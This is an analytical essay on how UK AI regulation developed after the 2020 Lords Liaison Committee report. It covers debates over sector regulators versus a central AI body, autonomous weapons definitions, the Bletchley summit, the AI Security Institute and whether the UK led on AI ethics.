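For *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, published in July 2022, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and remits about regulating AI and using it in their own work. They found that regulators needed to be much better prepared for both, and proposed a shared hub where regulators could pool expertise. Interviews are good evidence of what officials think they lack, but not of how well they regulate. The proposed hub is closer to the Standards Committee's permanent centre than to a one-off course.

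### From the 2022 debate to the white paper

Clement-Jones called for some common rules in the 2022 debate, having moved some way from his 2018 position. One of his reasons was that the EU's planned AI Act would apply outside the EU, so many British firms would have to meet a common set of rules whatever Parliament did.

Later in the debate, Lord Evans of Weardale, who chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life, still preferred the sector model in most areas. He expected AI to become an ordinary part of every industry, so he thought regulators should treat it as an ordinary part of regulating their industries. The Bishop of Oxford agreed that each field needed its own approach but said the country did not yet have a robust body to coordinate these approaches.

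Evans's argument is persuasive for banks and hospitals, whose regulators already watch their ordinary business closely. It is weaker for hiring, which every company does and no sector regulator watches closely.

The government chose the sector model in its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It gave regulators five principles to apply: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress (people can challenge a decision and have it put right). The principles had no statutory force, so regulators had no new duty to apply them and no new powers to do so. The other main element, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) explains, was a set of "central functions" to support the regulators, roughly the role the Liaison Committee had wanted for the CDEI and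 the Office for AI.

Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute told a parliamentary committee that he saw the white paper's choice as one between using existing regulators and setting up something new, rather than between sector and cross-sector regulation, as people were describing it. The correction is helpful because the ICO and the equality commission already work across every sector. Either could set common rules for hiring tools without the creation of an AI regulator.

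In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators develop their AI skills and tools. At least 13 UK regulators have remits that touch on AI, according to a 2026 count, so an equal split would have given each less than £800,000.

MPs on the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee did not think regulators had enough resources. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that their chair, Greg Clark, said it was "right to work through existing regulators" but worried that they were under-resourced compared with the big AI developers. He wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if any regulator turned out to lack the necessary powers.

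### Pressure for an AI bill

Labour won the election that July and promised a narrower law. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned legislation, ministers said they would seek to place requirements on developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". More than two years later, they had not introduced a bill, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

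The most thorough recent examination of the question is *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which the Joint Committee on Human Rights published on 14 September 2026. This committee of MPs and peers took more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions of oral evidence, compared with the Liaison Committee's single morning. Its witnesses included Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, as well as Microsoft, Meta and Google. The Liaison Committee had not questioned any companies.

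In February 2026 the committee asked three national regulators whether they could protect people's rights. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that the regulators wanted more funding and closer cooperation, and warned that new statutory powers alone would not be enough.

The committee concluded that the law on AI was "patchy and confused" and that no single body coordinated AI regulation. UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), which announced the findings, explains the main gaps. Existing law applies mostly when somebody uses a system, so responsibility falls on users more than designers. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block the release if they think the risk is unacceptable. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but only with the developers'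 consent.

The committee therefore asked for an AI bill and a single statutory body with power to issue codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. High-risk systems would need approval in advance, a stronger version of Kind's circuit breaker. According to Rijo, low-risk uses such as planning a social event would face lighter requirements, and the bill would set out broad principles and leave the detail to codes that regulators could update. This structure addresses much of the 2018 worry that a law would soon be out of date.

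Under the proposals, the hiring tool's developer would have to take steps to prevent harm, and the employers would have to tell applicants about the software and explain its purpose. A new regulator could look at all fifty employers together. But it would need specialists, and it would be competing for them with the regulators that had told the committee they were short of resources.

Since the 2020 report, peers have continued to disagree about whether existing regulators can handle AI. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who sat on the original AI committee, introduced an AI Regulation Bill in 2023, which did not become law. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Holmes (2026) argued that a voluntary approach covering only some fields "can no longer be accepted" and called for a cross-cutting law based on principles. When he secured a debate in June 2026, his fellow Conservative Lord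 Harper opposed a single AI regulator. Harper wanted existing regulators to apply a set of principles and balance them against their duties to support growth and innovation (Hansard, 2026).

Ministers have given mixed signals. Two days after the human rights report, Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a government spokesperson saying "we should not assume" the existing framework would always be sufficient. In October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as unable to agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover. That same month, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, ministers proposed adding powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

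A general AI law still looked unlikely in December. The government wanted international agreement on safeguards before introducing dedicated legislation at home, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, then told the BBC that a UK law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026) reported on 7 December.

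Reynolds's argument is a serious one for the most advanced models, whose developers are mostly foreign and could release them elsewhere first, but it is much weaker against requiring a supermarket to tell job applicants that software has assessed them.

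## Has the UK led other countries on AI ethics, as the committee hoped?

The UK has led other countries in testing the most advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, a kind of testing the committee's recommendations did not mention. The UK's record on ethics is weaker. The committee wanted the UK to set an ethical example and challenge governments that misused AI (recommendation 33), attract the world's best researchers (95 and 96), and bring its definition of autonomous weapons into line with its partners' (83).

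### Setting an example

The ambition dates from the 2018 inquiry, when Lord Clement-Jones said the UK could "lead the international community in AI's ethical development", according to UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee*. His committee proposed holding a global summit in London in 2019 to create a common ethical framework, The Verge Today reports. The Prime Minister took up the theme in a 2019 speech to the United Nations, and the Bishop of Oxford reminded ministers of it the following year (Hansard, 2020).

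By December 2020 the committee was less confident. It thought the UK had shown a commitment to work with others by joining bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of governments and experts launched that June. But the UK was "yet to take on a leading role", as CMS summarises the report. The committee also did not think the UK could offer the government's public-sector guidance as "a template for global use", in a passage that Lord McNally read out in the 2022 debate, according to Hansard. In recommendation 33 it said the CDEI and the government "should not be afraid to challenge" unethical uses of AI by other governments or organisations.

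Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute had told the committee that the ambition was fading. A year earlier she had heard much more talk of a "third way of ethical AI" for the UK and Europe, presumably an alternative to the American and Chinese approaches, but it no longer seemed to be at the top of the agenda. She allowed that the pandemic might explain the change (House of Lords Liaison Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2020).

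Kind's example of a country doing better was Canada, where public bodies had to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before buying or using an AI system. She called this duty the type of measure "that makes a world-leading country in ethical AI". A Canadian federal department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system in one of four risk levels. Higher levels require more safeguards, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. The UK's later transparency standard requires departments to describe their tools, but it does not require stronger safeguards for riskier ones.

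Ministers were more positive in the next session, whose transcript is also titled *Corrected oral evidence* (House of Lords Liaison Committee, 2020). Amanda Solloway said the UK ranked third in a global AI index by the news company Tortoise, behind the US and China. Caroline Dinenage said the UK had more billion-dollar technology companies than Germany, France and the Netherlands combined. Lorna Gratton, their official, said the UK had helped write the Global Partnership's founding documents and had published several guides to using AI ethically.

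The ranking is poor evidence of ethical leadership because, as Solloway herself explained, it was about investment and innovation. Founder membership is slightly better evidence, although the UK was one of fifteen founders and the idea came from Canada and France. The UK did contribute to the partnership's work. Joanna Shields, who ran the British company BenevolentAI, co-chaired the steering committee, according to a ministerial answer published by UK Parliament, and the Office for AI put more than £1 million into two of the partnership's research projects.

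The guidance was a weaker example to other countries because British public bodies had not been following it well. In September 2020 Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, listed some recent failures to the minister, Baroness Barran, including that summer's exam results and a Home Office system for handling visa applications, which he said was biased in favour of white applicants. The Home Office had scrapped the system shortly before a court was due to review it. According to Hansard, Barran replied that he had picked out the problems rather than the successes, such as using data to identify people who needed to shield from the virus.

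DCMS's answer to recommendation 33 covered only domestic policy and did not address the request to challenge other governments. The CDEI would have been an odd choice for this work, since it advised ministers and had no diplomats, but DCMS could have said so and passed the request to the Foreign Office.

The best example of a British ethical practice intended for other countries is the government's guidelines for buying AI, which it developed with the World Economic Forum. Lord Parkinson told peers in 2022 that this work had produced "AI procurement in a box", a framework for like-minded countries to adapt, but he did not name a country that had adopted it.

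### Attracting researchers

The committee began recommendation 95 by praising the UK's strong legal system, its leading universities and an industry ready to use AI. But in recommendation 96 it said there would be "great concern" if the country became, or seemed, less welcoming to top researchers. It wanted immigration rules that promoted AI research, and help for businesses to stay in the UK.

The timing explains the worry, because free movement between the UK and the EU ended two weeks after the committee published its report. A German computer scientist who could previously have taken a job in Edinburgh without a visa would now need one, so even a generous visa scheme would be an extra obstacle for Europeans.

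DCMS had most to say on this subject. It described a fast-track Global Talent visa with no cap on numbers or need for a job offer, a research agreement with the US, and £20 million in fellowships for fifteen AI researchers. The response is dated 24 February 2021 but says the visa scheme "will open on 20 February". The scheme had opened in February 2020, so ministers seem to have reused a pre-pandemic announcement to answer a question about post-pandemic rules.

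DCMS also cited a survey by the University of Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania, which asked AI researchers where they might work over the next three years. The UK came second with 35%, behind the US with 58%. But 44% said visa and immigration problems were serious in the UK, compared with nearly 70% for the US. The survey supports the committee's view that the UK was attractive but that immigration rules could make it less so.

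In 2022 Clement-Jones still had "strong concerns" about research visas. He was also worried about Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. DCMS had told the committee that British researchers would have access to it, but fifteen months later the UK and the EU had not agreed terms. He thought the failure could have a huge effect on the UK's international standing. The UK joined at the start of 2024, three years into the seven-year programme.

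Complaints about cost have continued. Derek Wann, head of chemistry at the University of York, told Chemistry World that Global Talent visas were useful but that high fees and strict rules on bringing family members were putting some applicants off. He was talking about chemists, but AI researchers in universities apply through the same system.

### Defining an autonomous weapon

In November 2020 the Prime Minister announced an Autonomy Development Centre to speed up military work on AI. The committee thought the UK's failure to align its definition of autonomous weapons with its partners' would inhibit the centre, and said fixing this must be the centre's "first priority". The 2018 committee had already complained that the Ministry of Defence defined "autonomous" unusually narrowly, reserving the word for systems that could understand a commander's broader intent. A government using that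 definition could say it had no autonomous weapons while owning some that other countries would call autonomous.

DCMS agreed that British definitions should not diverge from those of allies. It said the UK had accepted NATO's definition of an autonomous system, which is roughly a system that decides how to reach a goal within set limits. This definition covers robots that deliver supplies as well as robots that kill people. DCMS also supplied a table of definitions for autonomous weapons, which lists the UK as having "No operative definition".

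The table also shows that the UK's partners disagree with each other, which is a problem with the committee's request. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search an area for enemy radar and attack any it finds. Nobody has to approve each attack, but an operator watches and can call the drone back.

| Whose definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Is the drone an autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
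| United States | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention | Yes |
| France | It has no human supervision and no link at all to the chain of command | No |
| Red Cross | It can select and attack targets without human intervention | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No operative definition | No answer |

The UK could not have matched both the US and France, but it could have followed one of them or explained where it drew the line itself. DCMS argued that the question was "highly subjective" and that existing international law was adequate for new weapons. That may be legally defensible, but it makes it harder for Parliament to know which weapons ministers are promising not to build.

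Browne told the 2022 debate that this response alone justified the warning about complacency in the report's title. He wanted international regulation, and ultimately a ban on lethal weapons that operate without human control. He cited the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted sub-postmasters on evidence from faulty accounting software because the law presumed that computers worked correctly. He said the law needed "the opposite presumption" for lethal machines. Clement-Jones complained that the UK had "firmly set its face against" limits on such weapons in UN talks.

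Parkinson replied that no definition had international agreement. He said the UK was trying to build norms for the use of these weapons through the UN and would publish an updated position that summer. The Ministry of Defence published it in June 2022. The ministry said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without appropriate human involvement would be unacceptable, but it did not define an autonomous weapon.

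Browne had also said that the subject deserved its own inquiry, and the Lords soon held one. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, appeared in December 2023 and again asked the government to adopt a working definition. In an announcement from UK Parliament, the committee's chair said that ministers should develop AI weapons cautiously and "not at unacceptable cost to the UK's moral principles".

### From Bletchley to Paris

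The UK held a global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four years later than the 2018 committee had proposed. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration there, as did the EU. They mentioned fairness, privacy and bias, but focused on the risks of the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The government also created the AI Safety Institute to test those models. The US, Japan, Canada and others copied the UK by setting up similar bodies, which is the strongest evidence of British leadership on any AI issue since 2020.

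Another Lords committee, the Communications and Digital Committee, was not sure that AI ethics was the right thing for the UK to lead on. In February 2024 it said that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and risked losing international influence, according to the technology law site SCL. The criticism was only partly about ethics, as the committee also thought the government was missing opportunities (Antoniou, 2024, *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*).

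In February 2025, ministers narrowed the focus further when they renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. That same week, the UK and the US declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which called for AI to be inclusive, transparent and ethical. About sixty other countries supported it. A British spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

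The UK's refusal to sign the Paris declaration was not in itself unethical. The declaration was voluntary and vague, and the UK joined other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. The UK's stated objections were about governance and security, but a country that wanted to lead on AI ethics would have had good reason to help improve the text.

The government still says it wants to lead. Baroness Lloyd of Effra said in a written answer in March, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the UK had "sought to be a global leader in AI". She listed partnerships with Canada, France and the Netherlands, a technology deal with the US, and the summits that began at Bletchley. In June, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she told peers that the UK was well placed to lead, "including through our AI Security Institute".

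### Is this the leadership the committee wanted?

The institute's work can reasonably be seen as AI ethics. Its testing directly serves one of the five principles from 2018, that AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. So does its alignment project, which will give researchers up to £15 million to work on keeping advanced systems controllable, according to Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026). The Liaison Committee had also said it was time to stop discussing principles and start applying them, and testing models is a practical way to do that.

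But the case that the UK has not led is stronger. The committee's idea of ethics was much broader than the institute's work. The committee wanted national standards to deal with prejudice and bias, which ministers have said are not the institute's focus. It was also concerned with how police forces, employers and government departments use AI, while the institute mostly studies what the most powerful models can do. A model could pass all the institute's security tests and an employer could still use it to screen out women unfairly. The UK has also not matched the Canadian duty that Kind held up as an example, even though a British government could have imposed it on its own departments without any other country's agreement.

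The UK has had a better opportunity to lead on ethics through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation to which it still belongs after leaving the EU. The 2020 report said the UK was helping with the Council's early work on possible AI rules. That work led to the first legally binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the UK signed on the day it opened for signature in September 2024.

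A country that signs a treaty is not bound by it until it ratifies it. In June 2026 Clement-Jones, who had once advised the Council of Europe on AI, asked Lloyd when the UK would ratify the convention, and whether it should now champion binding obligations instead of voluntary commitments. Lloyd gave no date, but said the convention was "flexible", created no new human rights obligations, and would allow the UK to keep regulating AI sector by sector.
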